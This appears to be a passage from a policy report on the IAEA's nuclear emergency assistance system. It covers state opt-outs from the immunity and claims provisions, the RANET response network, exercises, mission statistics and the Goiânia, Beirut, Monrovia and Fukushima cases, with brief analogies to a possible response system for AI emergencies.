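| Claims and compensation (Article 10.2) | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Binding settlement of disputes (Article 13.2) | 35 | 1 | 0 |

The other limits on immunity come from Egypt, Sri Lanka and the United States. Egypt and Sri Lanka apply Article 8 subject to their own laws. The United States withholds from each state whatever immunity that state withholds from others, and does the same for claims. A few declarations are loosely worded, so a different reading could change the totals by one or two. Iraq, for example, used the opt-out in Article 10 to limit the immunity in Article 8, so it counts under both.

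Forty parties have limited their duties on immunity, on claims or on both. The other 91, including Germany, Brazil, Russia and Ukraine, accept both sets of rules as written. Eighteen of the 40 have opted out of both sets completely, including some large nuclear countries such as France, Canada, India, South Korea and Spain.

Partial opt-outs show what worried particular governments. Norway and Türkiye accepted the immunity from prosecution but not the immunity from civil suits. Denmark won't protect helpers from arrest or trial if they acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Japan's objection covers only income tax and similar taxes, and Eritrea's covers traffic violations and accidents involving helpers' own vehicles. Austria, China and Finland accept the rules on claims except in cases of gross negligence. If the scrapyard were in Austria and the technician had ignored an alarm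 for ten minutes, whether that counted as gross negligence could decide who paid €4.9 million.

A helper's position also depends on which set of rules the host has rejected. Australia accepts the rules on claims but isn't bound by the detailed immunities, so a foreign technician could face arrest and trial there, although Australia would have to cover the damages in a civil case. In Cambodia, which accepts the immunities but not the rules on claims, the technician would be immune from the local courts. However, the assisting state would have to bear the loss of its equipment and the cost of injuries to its staff, and could face claims in its own courts.

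Opting out can also leave a state's own teams with less legal protection abroad. The United Kingdom, like the United States, grants the Article 8 immunities to another state's team only as far as that state is bound to grant them to British helpers. A French team in Britain couldn't rely on the treaty for immunity from arrest, because France has refused to promise that immunity to anyone.

States don't have to explain why they opt out. A justice ministry may object to taking cases away from the courts, and a finance ministry to unlimited liability. A government that expects to send help more often than it receives it may also see little downside to opting out, since the duties apply only when it requests help. Opting out hasn't become more common lately. Cambodia and Myanmar opted out in 2022, but the four states that have joined since then made no declarations; the Treaty Database's log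 of changes confirms this for the latest three, Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Moser's commentary mentions the reservations on dispute settlement but doesn't assess the opt-outs on immunity and claims, which matter far more to a team deciding whether to deploy.

### What protection remains

The treaty does not let states opt out of Article 8.1, which requires the requesting state to give helpers the "necessary privileges, immunities and facilities" for their work. A lawyer for the technician could argue that immunity from arrest is necessary while the work lasts, because a technician in custody cannot recover a radioactive source. It is harder to argue that the technician also needs immunity from a lawsuit five years later.

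Governments disagree about how much Article 8.1 adds. Italy declared that the article covers only the privileges listed in the paragraphs that follow it. On that reading, a state that has opted out of Articles 8.2 and 8.3 owes very little under Article 8.1. Syria made a reservation to Article 8.1, although the treaty doesn't provide for one. Many parties have refused binding settlement of disputes, so a court may never decide who is right.

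A host that has opted out must still protect the helpers, return their equipment, and let the helpers it has accepted enter and leave the country. Other agreements also continue to apply. For instance, when the IAEA itself provides the help, the United Kingdom grants the immunities in a separate agreement on the agency's privileges, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1959.

Otherwise the two governments have to agree on protection for each operation. If they are in a hurry, they could copy the terms on liability and immunity from the 1984 guidelines. The Assistance Action Plan, which the requesting state, the assisting states and the IAEA all sign, can also cover legal terms. The host's signature is the weak point, because the official who signs will probably come from a health ministry or a nuclear regulator, and in many countries neither can bind a public prosecutor or take away a company's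 right to sue. If these protections require an act of parliament, the host has to pass it before the emergency.

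## The IAEA's network of registered response teams

Even good legal terms for assistance are of little use if nobody knows which country has the right experts. Article 2.4 of the Assistance Convention therefore requires each party to tell the IAEA what help it could make available, and on what terms. The treaty doesn't specify what form this information should take, how good a team has to be or who checks its quality. The IAEA has tried to fill those gaps with a network of response teams, which took it two attempts.

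### From ERNET to RANET

In September 2000 the IAEA's General Conference encouraged member states to contribute more to the international response to emergencies. The agency set up the Emergency Response Network (ERNET) the same year. It wanted teams that could respond quickly and, in principle, within their own region, and it published a manual with the criteria they had to meet. Few states joined. In June 2003 the competent authorities recommended a meeting on how to improve participation. That meeting, in March 2004, produced a new concept and a completely new manual, which the competent authorities accepted in July 2005. The IAEA then renamed the network RANET and issued the manual in 2006.

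The IAEA (2018) says the new draft resolved "the critical issues that had been hindering participation", but doesn't name them. The current rules suggest what they may have been. A state can register just one laboratory, its experts can help without leaving their offices, and it can turn down any request. If ERNET asked governments for complete teams ready to travel, many may have had none to spare. Others may have feared that listing a team meant promising to send it.

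The redesigned network began work when Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the United States made the first pledges, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Response Network Launches*. Warren Stern, then head of the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, said it had worked with a group of countries on the design.

Later editions of the manual widened the network. The 2010 edition rearranged the categories of help to make registration easier. After a review of the Fukushima accident, the 2013 edition added advice on bringing a damaged reactor or other nuclear plant under control. Until then, according to the IAEA (2013), RANET had focused on managing the consequences of an emergency rather than on the site itself. The 2018 edition added the mapping of radiation data and made clear that the network covers emergencies of any origin, including deliberate attacks.

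A response network for AI emergencies could easily have the same gap that the IAEA closed in 2013. If the network listed only people who can restore a hospital's records, a government could not use it to find someone to stop the AI system that was deleting those records.

### What states register

A state registers its National Assistance Capabilities, meaning the experts, equipment and materials it could offer. The 2018 registration form divides them into eight functional areas and 46 specific capabilities:

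| Functional area | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installation assessment and advice | 8 | Reactor design, reactor operations, accident analysis |
| Source search and recovery | 5 | Searching on foot, from the air or at sea; recovering the source |
| Radiation survey | 5 | Measuring contamination from the ground or the air |
| Sampling and analysis | 6 | Taking soil samples, laboratory tests, managing evidence |
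| Radiological assessment and advice | 8 | Forecasting how a radioactive cloud will spread, advice on public health |
| Decontamination | 2 | Expert advice, practical support |
| Medical support | 4 | Sorting patients by urgency, emergency treatment, psychological support |
| Dose assessment | 8 | Estimating a patient's dose from damage to chromosomes in the blood |

A state offering reactor advice also has to name the reactor types its experts know, because an engineer who has spent a career on one design may be of little help with another.

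The state then marks whether it can provide each capability by sending a field assistance team to the scene, through external based support, or both. External based support is expert help from the assisting state's own offices, hospitals or laboratories. For example, a field team can draw blood from exposed patients and send it to a laboratory abroad, where specialists estimate the doses. Those specialists have all their equipment at hand and need no visas, transport or immunity from arrest in the requesting state, but they depend on whoever collects the samples. External based support would probably carry over to AI more easily than the rest of RANET, because an analyst abroad could often examine copies of a system's files and logs without waiting for a physical shipment.

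Members of field teams also need valid passports, current vaccinations and medical clearance for fieldwork, and each must sign a statement of willingness to respond. A team should be able to bring protective equipment for its first 72 hours. Where the disaster has destroyed local services, it should also bring its own food and water for that time.

The manual also sets minimum specifications for instruments. A surface contamination monitor, for instance, should detect beta radiation at 1 becquerel per square centimetre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay a second). Teams should calibrate their instruments every year and check them before and after use. The manual has no specific criteria for specialised equipment.

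Under a companion set of guidelines, teams report ground contamination in the same unit and set their satellite navigation to match the map they are using, so that readings from several countries can be combined. Fallout forecasts are harder to standardise because different computer models produce different results, so the IAEA has arranged for the World Meteorological Organization to supply a standard set of predictions. AI security institutes would have more to do, since they have no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is.

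A competent authority signs the application and sends it through the foreign ministry or the country's mission to the IAEA. The agency checks the application against the manual's specifications and must give reasons if it refuses to register a capability. States outside the treaty can register as well. Every member pays for the upkeep of its own teams and must review its entry at least every two years.

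Registration doesn't commit a state to send anyone. When the United Arab Emirates joined, for example, Gulf Today (2024) reported that any help the country offered would still be subject to its own approval process.

Competent authorities can also register private companies' staff and equipment, but they must first certify them as suitable and then keep the certification up to date. A foreign government that borrows a company's robot therefore has another government's assurance that it is fit for the job. AI would need a rule like this even more, because many of the people who best understand an advanced model work for the company that built it.

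The register's weak point is quality control. The IAEA may send a team to review a registered capability only if the state requests it and approves the reviewers. If the reviewers find the capability inadequate, the IAEA removes it from the register until the state fixes the problem at its own expense. A government that doubts its own team therefore has little reason to request a review. The agency can also learn about teams by watching them in exercises, so the entries of states that practise most are probably the most reliable.

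### One request from start to finish

The manual includes a sample Assistance Action Plan for an invented emergency, and its dates illustrate how the system is meant to work. Radioactive contamination is found in a town in "State E", and some residents have received too much radiation. On 29 March the country's atomic authority asks the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre for help. The centre prefers requests on an online form but also takes them by fax or telephone. State E has to give the place and time of the emergency, name a contact for the agency, and indicate which of the eight kinds of help it needs.

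In Vienna, the emergency response manager confirms that this is a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an Assistance Officer to handle the request. The officer searches the register for the capabilities State E needs. If no state has registered them, the officer can approach countries that have shown them in an exercise or an earlier emergency. If the situation is too unclear to tell which capabilities are needed, the officer can recommend a fact-finding mission, which the manual calls an assessment mission.

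The officer next alerts the contact points of the states that might help. The IAEA shares the request only with states that have registered the relevant capability and any others that State E has named, which should reassure a government that fears publicity. Each of those states checks whether its experts are free and, if they are, makes an offer. State E decides which offers to accept.

The Assistance Officer then draws up the Assistance Action Plan with all the governments involved. The IAEA's centre nominates an Assistance Mission Leader, and all of them must accept the nominee. In the sample, officials from the IAEA and four assisting states sign on 29 March, State E signs on 30 March, and the plan takes effect the next day. Assisting states activate their teams only after the requesting state has accepted the plan.

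Three field teams, with 15 members in all, reach the town on 3 April and form a joint assistance team. Their leaders make up its command, chaired by the Assistance Mission Leader. The fourth assisting state sends nobody, but its national laboratory and a research institute work remotely. The field teams measure contamination, take samples, examine patients and advise the government until 8 April, and leave on 11 April. The last laboratory results are due on 12 April.

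The team in this invented case arrives five days after the request. The IAEA presumably chose dates it considered realistic for a contained emergency, but a team on this timetable would miss the early phase of a nuclear accident. Governments can get information or simple advice faster, because neither requires an Assistance Action Plan. An expert could be on the telephone to State E on the first day. In an AI emergency, help in the first hours would probably have to come this way.

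The IAEA declares the operation over when the mission leader reports that all tasks are complete. State E or any assisting state can end its part earlier. The agency can also stop the whole mission if nobody fixes unsafe conditions or if the requesting state doesn't keep to the plan. This gives the agency more power than the treaty's termination clause spells out. The mission leader writes a first report within a week. The IAEA issues a full report within 60 days and shares it with the rest of the network only if the parties involved agree.

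### What the Assistance Action Plan settles

The governments, the IAEA and any other international organisation that takes part sign the plan. Before signing, they must all agree on the tasks and dates, the members and leaders of each team, and the arrangements for money, safety, confidential information, public statements, immunities and ending the work. The sample plan even lists hotel rooms, interpreters and a printer, which State E provides free of charge.

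On several points the plan gives helpers more than the treaty does. The treaty contains no right of access, but the manual's instructions for writing a plan have the host grant "unfettered access" to all the people, places and information that the mission needs. A host with something to hide could still refuse to sign, or deny access later, but then the IAEA would have grounds to stop the mission. The treaty also doesn't mention experts who work from abroad. The plan partly fills this gap by naming a leader for each group that provides external based support, though the manual calls this person a "leader/liaison" and doesn't specify whether the requesting state can give the leader orders.

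The sample also allows more sharing of lessons than Article 6 does. Everyone involved may use parts of the mission's reports to pass on what they learned, as long as they leave out medical, personal and other classified details. An engineer who discovered a design fault would therefore have a better chance of warning colleagues at home. But the sample's publicity rules are stricter than the treaty's. Team members may not speak to the media before, during or after the mission unless State E agrees and the IAEA's press office has been consulted.

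The legal protection is weaker. The sample's section on immunities covers the IAEA, its officials and its experts, under the agency's own 1959 agreement. It doesn't mention people sent by the assisting states, so they would have to either argue that they count as the agency's experts or rely on Article 8. For claims, the sample only refers to Article 10. If State E had opted out of that article, lawyers could argue for years about whether the reference made it apply again. Governments that want firm protection would need to rewrite these sections in about a day.

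The section on money is clearer. Three of the assisting states charge nothing, and the fourth wants repayment for any specialised hospital treatment. (The annex on that state nevertheless lists no special conditions, which is the kind of slip that could cause an argument over the bill.)

### How many states take part

RANET has grown slowly. Denmark became its 30th member in 2016, according to the IAEA (2016), and the network had 34 members in early 2019. The IAEA announced Brazil as the 36th member and later Saudi Arabia as the 37th. Membership reached 41 in November 2023 and 43 by March 2024. It was still 43 in February 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Capacity Building Centre's Workshop on Communication with the Public* (2026), although at least three more states had joined the treaty in the meantime.

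RANET has about one member for every three states in the Assistance Convention. States that haven't registered aren't necessarily breaking the treaty, because Article 2.4 applies only within the limits of a state's capabilities and, under the manual, registration in RANET is one way to comply with it. Many parties may have nothing to offer that a neighbour doesn't already have.

The capabilities that members have registered matter more to a state that needs help than the number of members. A country with a single laboratory counts the same in these totals as the United States. Twenty members that can only measure soil samples won't help a government that needs a particular type of reactor repaired. The total also doesn't show how many teams would be available on a given day, because each member decides whether its teams are available only when a request arrives.

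### What exercises test

The IAEA practises the system through convention exercises (ConvEx). It ran 13 between July 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Most were narrow. For example, four focused on judging how an emergency would develop, and another tested how ten international organisations provide information during an emergency.

One annual exercise tests how states request and offer help. Sinead Harvey of the IAEA described the 2019 round, in which 39 states and three international organisations took part over three days. The organisers sent the authorities a set of invented emergencies, and the exercise began on 26 March with a first trigger message. Such an exercise can reveal an out-of-date telephone number, an official who doesn't know the form, or an authority that takes two days to answer. Any of these could ruin a real request, and all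 are easy to fix. But offers are easy to make in an exercise, because the official doesn't have to persuade a minister to send the country's best radiation doctors abroad while voters are worrying about the same fallout.

The largest exercises simulate a disaster at a real plant. Romania hosted the seventh in June 2025, a 36-hour exercise based on a severe emergency at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant. Romania made a simulated request for assistance, and field teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States practised measuring radiation. *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis*, a report from JOIFF, an association of industrial emergency services, describes joint work from the air and on the ground, though its list of teams leaves out Israel.

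The exercise was a serious test of whether teams from different countries can work together, but a much weaker test of whether they would arrive in an emergency. The teams had come to Cernavodă for a workshop that the IAEA had prepared in advance, and the agency had held online training in May for countries that had signed up for the exercise. Nobody had to find an aircraft at short notice or deal with customs officers who didn't know about the Assistance Convention. The host had also agreed months earlier to play a country requesting help, so the exercise couldn't test whether a frightened government would ask for it.

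A joint team exercise in Japan from 9 to 13 March 2026 was more technical. Experts from France, Romania, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sweden, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States met at an IAEA training centre in Fukushima Prefecture. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, they measured radiation around the prefecture, including at interim storage facilities, and practised turning the data into recommendations on how to protect the public. Practising that last step is valuable because a government that asks for help needs to know whether to evacuate a district, and it can't tell from the readings alone. France, Sweden and the United States took part in the exercises in both Romania and Japan, so some of their experts may already know one another when a real request comes.

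The IAEA added the new capabilities in the 2018 manual in response to a large exercise in 2013 and a questionnaire it sent to members in 2016. In July 2025 it reported that it was revising the manual again, along with the templates for Assistance Action Plans, this time because of recent real requests in which states had asked for equipment.

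## How often help has been requested, and three requests that were met

Governments request help far more often in exercises than in real events. In a single exercise in March 2021, 18 states acted as countries needing help, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of its 2021 annual report. The agency sent 23 real assistance missions in the 16 years to the end of 2020.

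The IAEA runs these missions through its Incident and Emergency Centre, which it set up in 2005. The agency reports that in the centre's first 20 years it responded to more than 700 events and sent field missions in 26 cases.

### The yearly counts

The figures for 2005 to 2019 come from a chart in the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* for 2019, and those for 2020 come from the next year's chapter of the same title. The 2005 to 2019 figures add up to 3,065 recorded events and 486 responses, which match the totals in *Incident and Emergency Centre*, an IAEA leaflet for the centre's 15th anniversary.

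| Year | Events recorded | Events with a response | Offers of good offices | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 170 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 2006 | 168 | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| 2007 | 140 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 2008 | 183 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 211 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 148 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2011 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2012 | 219 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| 2013 | 219 | 51 | 18 | 2 |
| 2014 | 240 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
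| 2015 | 264 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 2016 | 234 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| 2017 | 206 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 313 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 245 | 56 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 177 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3,242 | 540 | 125 | 23 |

A recorded event is anything that involves radiation or is suspected of involving it. The agency may hear of it from a government, an earthquake alert or a news report, so many of these events need no help. A "response" may also involve very little. The 2020 chart labels the same column as events with "interactions" between the centre and member states, which could mean only an exchange of messages. The figure of more than 700 responses probably counts interactions of this kind. In these statistics, an offer of good offices means that the agency tells a state it is available to provide or arrange help on request.

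The agency therefore sent 1.4 missions a year, or about one for every 23 events it responded to and one for every 141 it recorded. The 20-year totals give slightly lower rates of 1.3 missions a year and at most one for every 27 responses. No year up to 2020 had more than three missions, and two years had none.

From 2018 to 2020 the centre responded to 57 events a year, twice the average for the previous 13 years. Missions rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 a year, and with numbers this small, that rise could easily be chance.

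The counts can be misleading. The year 2011 had the fewest recorded events and the fewest responses, although the Fukushima disaster happened that year. Each event counts once, however large, and the disaster probably left the centre's staff little time for smaller ones.

The agency's chapter for 2021 gives no total for events, but it reports the agency's first virtual assistance mission, which used RANET capabilities to help Thailand. For 2023, the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* gives 107 incidents reported by member states, and the IAEA gives 178 for 2024. The 2024 figure isn't directly comparable with the 177 events of 2020, because the 2020 count also included events that the agency noticed itself.

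The agency's total was 23 missions up to 2020 and 26 over the full 20 years, which leaves three after 2020, presumably including one to Liberia in 2024. If the agency counted both totals the same way, field missions have become rarer. Help may not have become rarer overall, because a count of field missions wouldn't include a virtual mission like Thailand's.

### What the counts leave out

The table counts missions, not requests, so it omits cases where a government asked for a team but got advice by telephone or found nobody willing to come. It also doesn't show how many of the 125 offers governments accepted.

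The mission totals combine formal requests under the Assistance Convention with requests from IAEA members outside it, such as Liberia's. The charts don't separate the two, so readers can't tell from them how often states have relied on the treaty itself.

Help that governments arrange directly with each other is not counted. A health ministry that borrows a specialist from a neighbouring country, or a hospital that gets a drug from a laboratory abroad, may never need to involve the IAEA. There is no good way to estimate how much of this happens, but the Brazilian case suggests that it can be as important as the help the agency arranges.

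The yearly series also starts 19 years after the two conventions. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*, the agency has been able to respond to emergencies since governments concluded them. For 1986 to 2004, the main evidence is accounts of individual accidents. In 1988 the agency said it intended to review every serious radiological accident and publish a detailed account. Because these accounts cover the worst accidents, they are a poor guide to how often governments asked for help with smaller ones.

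### Goiânia, 1987

The accident in Goiânia, where scavengers broke open a radiotherapy machine, was the first test of the IAEA's role under the Assistance Convention. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) traces the accident to the end of 1985, when a private clinic moved to new premises, left the machine behind and didn't tell the licensing authority. On 13 September 1987, two people took out the part that held the caesium, according to *Radiation sources*, a summary in the IAEA's bulletin.

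For the next two weeks, doctors mistook the symptoms for allergies, food poisoning or tropical disease. A scrap dealer's wife, who later died, connected the illnesses with the glowing powder. On 28 September, she and an employee took what was left of the source across the city by bus to the public health department, where she put it on a doctor's desk.

The next morning a medical physicist who happened to be visiting the city borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. The needle went to the top of the scale whichever way he pointed it, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the health department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

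The source had been loose for 16 days when Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) learned of the accident at three in the afternoon of 29 September, so no foreign helper could have arrived before then. CNEN's emergency coordinator was in the city shortly after midnight. By 3 October, CNEN had found the main contaminated sites and brought the situation under control.

Staff checked about 112,000 people for contamination at a football stadium and elsewhere, and found it on or inside 249 of them. Twenty people went to hospital, and four died within four weeks of admission. Workers demolished seven houses and filled more than 275 lorries with waste.

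Brazil informed the IAEA soon after discovering the accident and requested help under the new treaty. The agency arranged for American medical experts, some of its own specialists, and dosimeters (devices that record a person's radiation dose) and monitoring equipment from six countries. Argentina, France, West Germany, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also sent experts and equipment directly to Brazil. All of these except Argentina and the Soviet Union helped through the agency as well. A count of the agency's missions alone would leave out a large part of this operation.

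It's harder to say what Brazil couldn't have done alone. The IAEA's report concludes that CNEN's institutes could do everything necessary, from estimating doses to treating patients and cleaning up the city. This may overstate their abilities a little, because the report relies mainly on information from experts chosen by the Brazilian government. But the conclusion fits the chronology, in which Brazilians did all the urgent work.

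There were shortages, though. Doctors gave 46 people Prussian blue, a compound that speeds up the removal of caesium from the body. They expected Brazil's stocks to run out quickly, so they requested more from a research institute in West Germany. CNEN also needed many more radiation monitors than it had at the start.

The IAEA's most useful help may have been a fellowship it gave before the accident. One of the first doctors on the case had used it to study radiation accidents intensively for three months, and had finished only months earlier. None of the staff at the hospital that took the patients had such training, and they left the patients unattended until the specialists arrived.

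CNEN directed the operation throughout and coordinated the international help, so the case supports the treaty's rule that the host state directs the assistance. It's an easy test of the rule, because CNEN was competent.

Foreign help could not have prevented the exposures that killed four people, because they happened before anyone raised the alarm. Its effect on the survivors is uncertain, but it did help with treatment, and with measurements during a clean-up that lasted until March 1988.

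In Goiânia, humidity interfered with several types of instrument, and digital displays were hard to read in bright sun through the plastic bags that kept out rain and contamination. Staff had to use unfamiliar instruments, and inconsistent ways of taking measurements caused further problems. These were practical reasons for the common standards that RANET later adopted.

In its own list of lessons, CNEN wanted international organisations to consider keeping a record of available equipment and a set ready to ship. It also wanted easier customs rules. It concluded that the effectiveness of foreign help depends on the "infrastructure of the country concerned". This is a problem for any assistance system, because the countries that most need help are often the least able to use it.

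According to *Goiania's Legacy*, an article from the International Radiation Protection Association, Brazil's request that the IAEA draw lessons from the accident led to more open reporting of later ones. Brazil had another reason to be open, because rumours were already doing damage. Sales of the state's main products fell by a quarter after the accident, and some people shunned relatives from the city.

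### Beirut, 2020

On 4 August 2020 a huge explosion devastated the port of Beirut. Lebanon asked the IAEA to help determine whether radiation levels had risen.

Lebanese experts had already surveyed the scene and sampled food, seawater, soil and building material, and had found nothing unusual. But they couldn't provide independent confirmation, and many residents may have had little reason to trust an official assurance after a disaster of that size.

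The team consisted of four experts from Denmark and France and four IAEA staff. A photograph in the agency's annual report shows members at work in a scrapyard on 14 September, 41 days after the explosion. The agency doesn't explain the delay. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since the IAEA also moved that August's RANET exercise in Japan online.

The Lebanese authorities asked the team mainly to check Lebanon's own measurements. The team found only natural background radiation. Laboratories in France and Switzerland reached the same conclusion after analysing samples that the Lebanese had collected, so the mission combined a field team with external based support. According to the IAEA, the team would have detected an increase despite the delay. This must be right for long-lived substances such as caesium-137, but some others decay almost completely within six weeks.

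The mission also helped the authorities confirm that radioactive sources at two hospitals close to the explosion were safe. Damage to the buildings could have left the sources exposed or easy to steal. The team recommended better security, warning signs and training for scrapyard workers, and the agency donated handheld detectors and trained people to use them.

The mission's main finding was that Beirut had no radiation problem to fix. The mission was still valuable because people outside the Lebanese government had checked. Bilal Nsouli, the head of the Lebanese Atomic Energy Commission, called it an important step in reassuring the public.

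A government that has shut down a dangerous AI system may need outsiders for the same reason. Its neighbours would want to know that no copies were still running, and they might not take its word for it. But confirmation after 41 days would be of little use if a surviving copy could cause harm within hours.

### Monrovia, 2024

Liberia's request was much smaller. In May 2024 its Environmental Protection Agency contacted the IAEA after staff found radiation coming from an unknown object in a maintenance room at the country's main hospital, the John F. Kennedy Medical Centre. According to the IAEA, a slow response could have disrupted care for thousands of patients.

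After drawing up a plan, the IAEA sent the coordinator of its response system and a specialist in disused sources. They arrived on 21 May. Liberia had made the request earlier that month, so the wait was less than three weeks, though the source had probably been there much longer. The room had once been a scrap metal store, and the team concluded that the source came from an old brachytherapy machine, which treats tumours by placing radiation inside the body.

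By the day after they arrived, the two specialists had identified the material as caesium-137, taken it out of a stormwater drain and secured it in a shielded container. They also surveyed the area and judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had received a harmful dose, and the hospital stayed open.

Liberia's own staff had found the radiation, and its environmental agency supplied the shielded container and worked with the team. But the country lacked people who could work out what the source was and remove it safely. Two specialists provided that expertise, and neither had to take over any of the government's powers. Monrovia is therefore the closest of the three cases to a government that controls a dangerous AI system and doesn't know how to stop it.

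Liberia wasn't a party to the Assistance Convention at the time, but the IAEA handled the request under the treaty's operational arrangements. Florian Baciu, the IAEA's response system coordinator, explained that international help is available to any state that needs it.

The specialists also went without some of the usual legal protection. Liberia had not accepted the treaty's rules on immunity. The IAEA factsheet *Liberia, Republic of* shows that the country accepted the agency's separate agreement on privileges and immunities only on 18 September 2024, four months after the mission. The IAEA was evidently still willing to send two people for a short job, but a state asked to send its own surgeons or a €600,000 robot might have been more cautious.

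Liberia joined the Assistance Convention and five other IAEA legal instruments at the agency's General Conference that September. Liberia and the IAEA also discussed setting up a national register of radioactive sources, which would make another forgotten source less likely. *EPA Reaffirms Commitment To Radiation Safety In Liberia*, a statement from the country's information ministry (MICAT), describes training for hospital radiographers and a plan to give them dosimeters. The successful mission brought Liberia into the treaty. Governments designing an AI agreement could likewise help states before they join, although that would weaken the incentive to join before an emergency.

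### Is the system little needed?

The count may be low because few emergencies call for a foreign team. The IAEA's review of the Goiânia accident reproduces a worldwide list of 80 serious radiation accidents reported from 1945 to 1987, fewer than two a year, which caused 59 deaths. The list excludes accidents involving patients and exposures from Chernobyl outside the plant, and the agency acknowledges that some accidents may have gone unreported. Still, if serious accidents are that rare, 1.4 missions a year is not obviously too few.

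Many of those accidents also happened in countries with good laboratories and hospitals. Brazil managed the worst part of the Goiânia accident by itself, and a richer country that had lost an industrial radioactive source would often have no reason to ask the IAEA for help. For most other events, advice may be enough. Five out of six events in the IAEA's records up to 2020 didn't lead to any recorded interaction with a member state.

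One weakness of this explanation is that a government can only ask for help with an emergency it knows about. In Goiânia the source was loose for more than two weeks before anyone measured it. The source in Monrovia sat in a drain for an unknown time. Countries with few detectors and few trained doctors will find fewer of their accidents, so the countries that most need help may request it least. Baciu made the related point about Liberia that without resources and training, even a fairly minor event can become an emergency.

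The low count therefore measures demand only from states that have noticed a problem. The need is larger, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Is it little trusted, or too slow?

The other explanation is that governments need help but don't want it from this system. The gap between offers and missions seems to support this. Up to 2020, the IAEA offered its good offices 125 times and sent 23 missions, so at least 102 offers didn't lead to a mission. From 2012 to 2014, it made 52 offers and sent seven missions.

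That is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because a government may turn down an offer when its own experts have already dealt with the problem, or accept it and receive advice from a distance. The agency may also make offers as a precaution. The charts show that the number of offers fell from 17 in 2014 to six in 2015 and one in 2020, but not why. The cause could as easily be a change in the agency's habits as in what governments wanted.

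The three cases suggest that states trust the IAEA, at least when they ask for help. Lebanon wanted the IAEA because the agency's findings would carry more weight than Lebanon's own. Liberia turned to the agency without belonging to the treaty. In Goiânia, four countries helped both directly and through the agency, which suggests that direct help was a supplement to the agency's help and not a rejection of it. But these are all requests that were met, so they can't show why other governments didn't ask. Governments with more to hide, or with a war on their territory, may trust an international team much less.

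The complaint that help is slow is more convincing. In a 2010 IAEA test, faxes couldn't reach 23% of the official contact points, and only half of the contact points replied. Of the competent authorities alerted, 78% replied in time. Communications have improved since then, but field missions still take time. The team sent to Lebanon was at work about six weeks after the explosion, and the team sent to Liberia took up to three weeks to arrive.

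The delay did little harm in Beirut or Monrovia, because Beirut turned out to have no radiation problem and the hospital in Monrovia could keep people away from one room. In Goiânia, the fatal delay came before the request. None of these three cases tested whether a foreign team can arrive in time to stop an emergency that is getting worse by the hour, and few others on record have.

Low demand seems to explain more of the count than distrust does, at least for small emergencies. Slow help probably matters too, because a government that expects to wait a week or more will look for something faster. Better evidence would require the IAEA to publish the date of every request, the date help arrived, and the requests and offers that did not lead to assistance.

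The number of nuclear requests is weak evidence of how many to expect for AI. Radioactive sources tend to go missing one at a time, and the IAEA sent no more than three missions in any year up to 2020. A fault in a widely used AI model could affect a dozen countries in the same week. They would all ask for the same few experts, and the governments that employ those experts might need them at home.

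## Fukushima, Ukraine and Iran: large emergencies and the limits of a request

In Goiânia, Beirut and Monrovia, a government with a fairly contained problem asked for help and got it. Larger emergencies put more strain on an arrangement that starts with a request. In 2011, Japan had the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl and didn't use the Assistance Convention. Ukraine made a very large request in 2022, but another state's army holds its biggest nuclear plant. In March 2026, the IAEA tried to reach Iran's nuclear regulator during a war but got no answer.

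### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The operators couldn't cool the reactors, and the fuel in three of them melted. The IAEA records that Japan did not request assistance under the treaty and that RANET played no part in the response.

Japan got a lot of foreign help without using the treaty, mostly from governments it dealt with directly. The US Department of Energy sent more than 30 people, with detectors that could map fallout from the air. American reactor experts advised officials in Tokyo, and the US Navy supplied barges of fresh water for cooling. South Korea sent boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps prevent a chain reaction. In April, American robots went into reactor buildings where the radiation was too strong for people to work for long. Within days of the accident, Japan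 had also asked the IAEA for expert missions, again without using the treaty, and the agency's teams measured radiation around the region.

The Japanese government doesn't seem to have given a formal reason for this. The American alliance probably explains much of it, because tens of thousands of US troops were already in Japan and the two governments didn't need an intermediary. RANET also had little to offer at the plant, since it had no category for advice on a damaged reactor until 2013.

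A third problem was that Japan struggled to handle the offers it received. More than 160 countries and regions offered help with the earthquake, the tsunami or the nuclear accident. In a June 2011 report to the IAEA, the Japanese government admitted that it had been unable to respond properly, because nobody in the government had the job of matching foreign offers to what the country needed. This would have hampered help by any route.

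The Japanese government quickly received the right help from the United States but failed to use it. Within about ten days of the earthquake, the United States had given Japan maps of measured fallout, which showed a band of heavy contamination north-west of the plant. The two Japanese agencies that received the maps neither published them nor passed them to the prime minister's office, although people were still living in some of the affected areas.

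Fukushima is therefore weak evidence that governments distrust the treaty. It mostly shows that a rich country with a powerful ally can do without the treaty. A poorer country without such an ally would have had to rely on the IAEA's network, which wasn't ready for a reactor accident.

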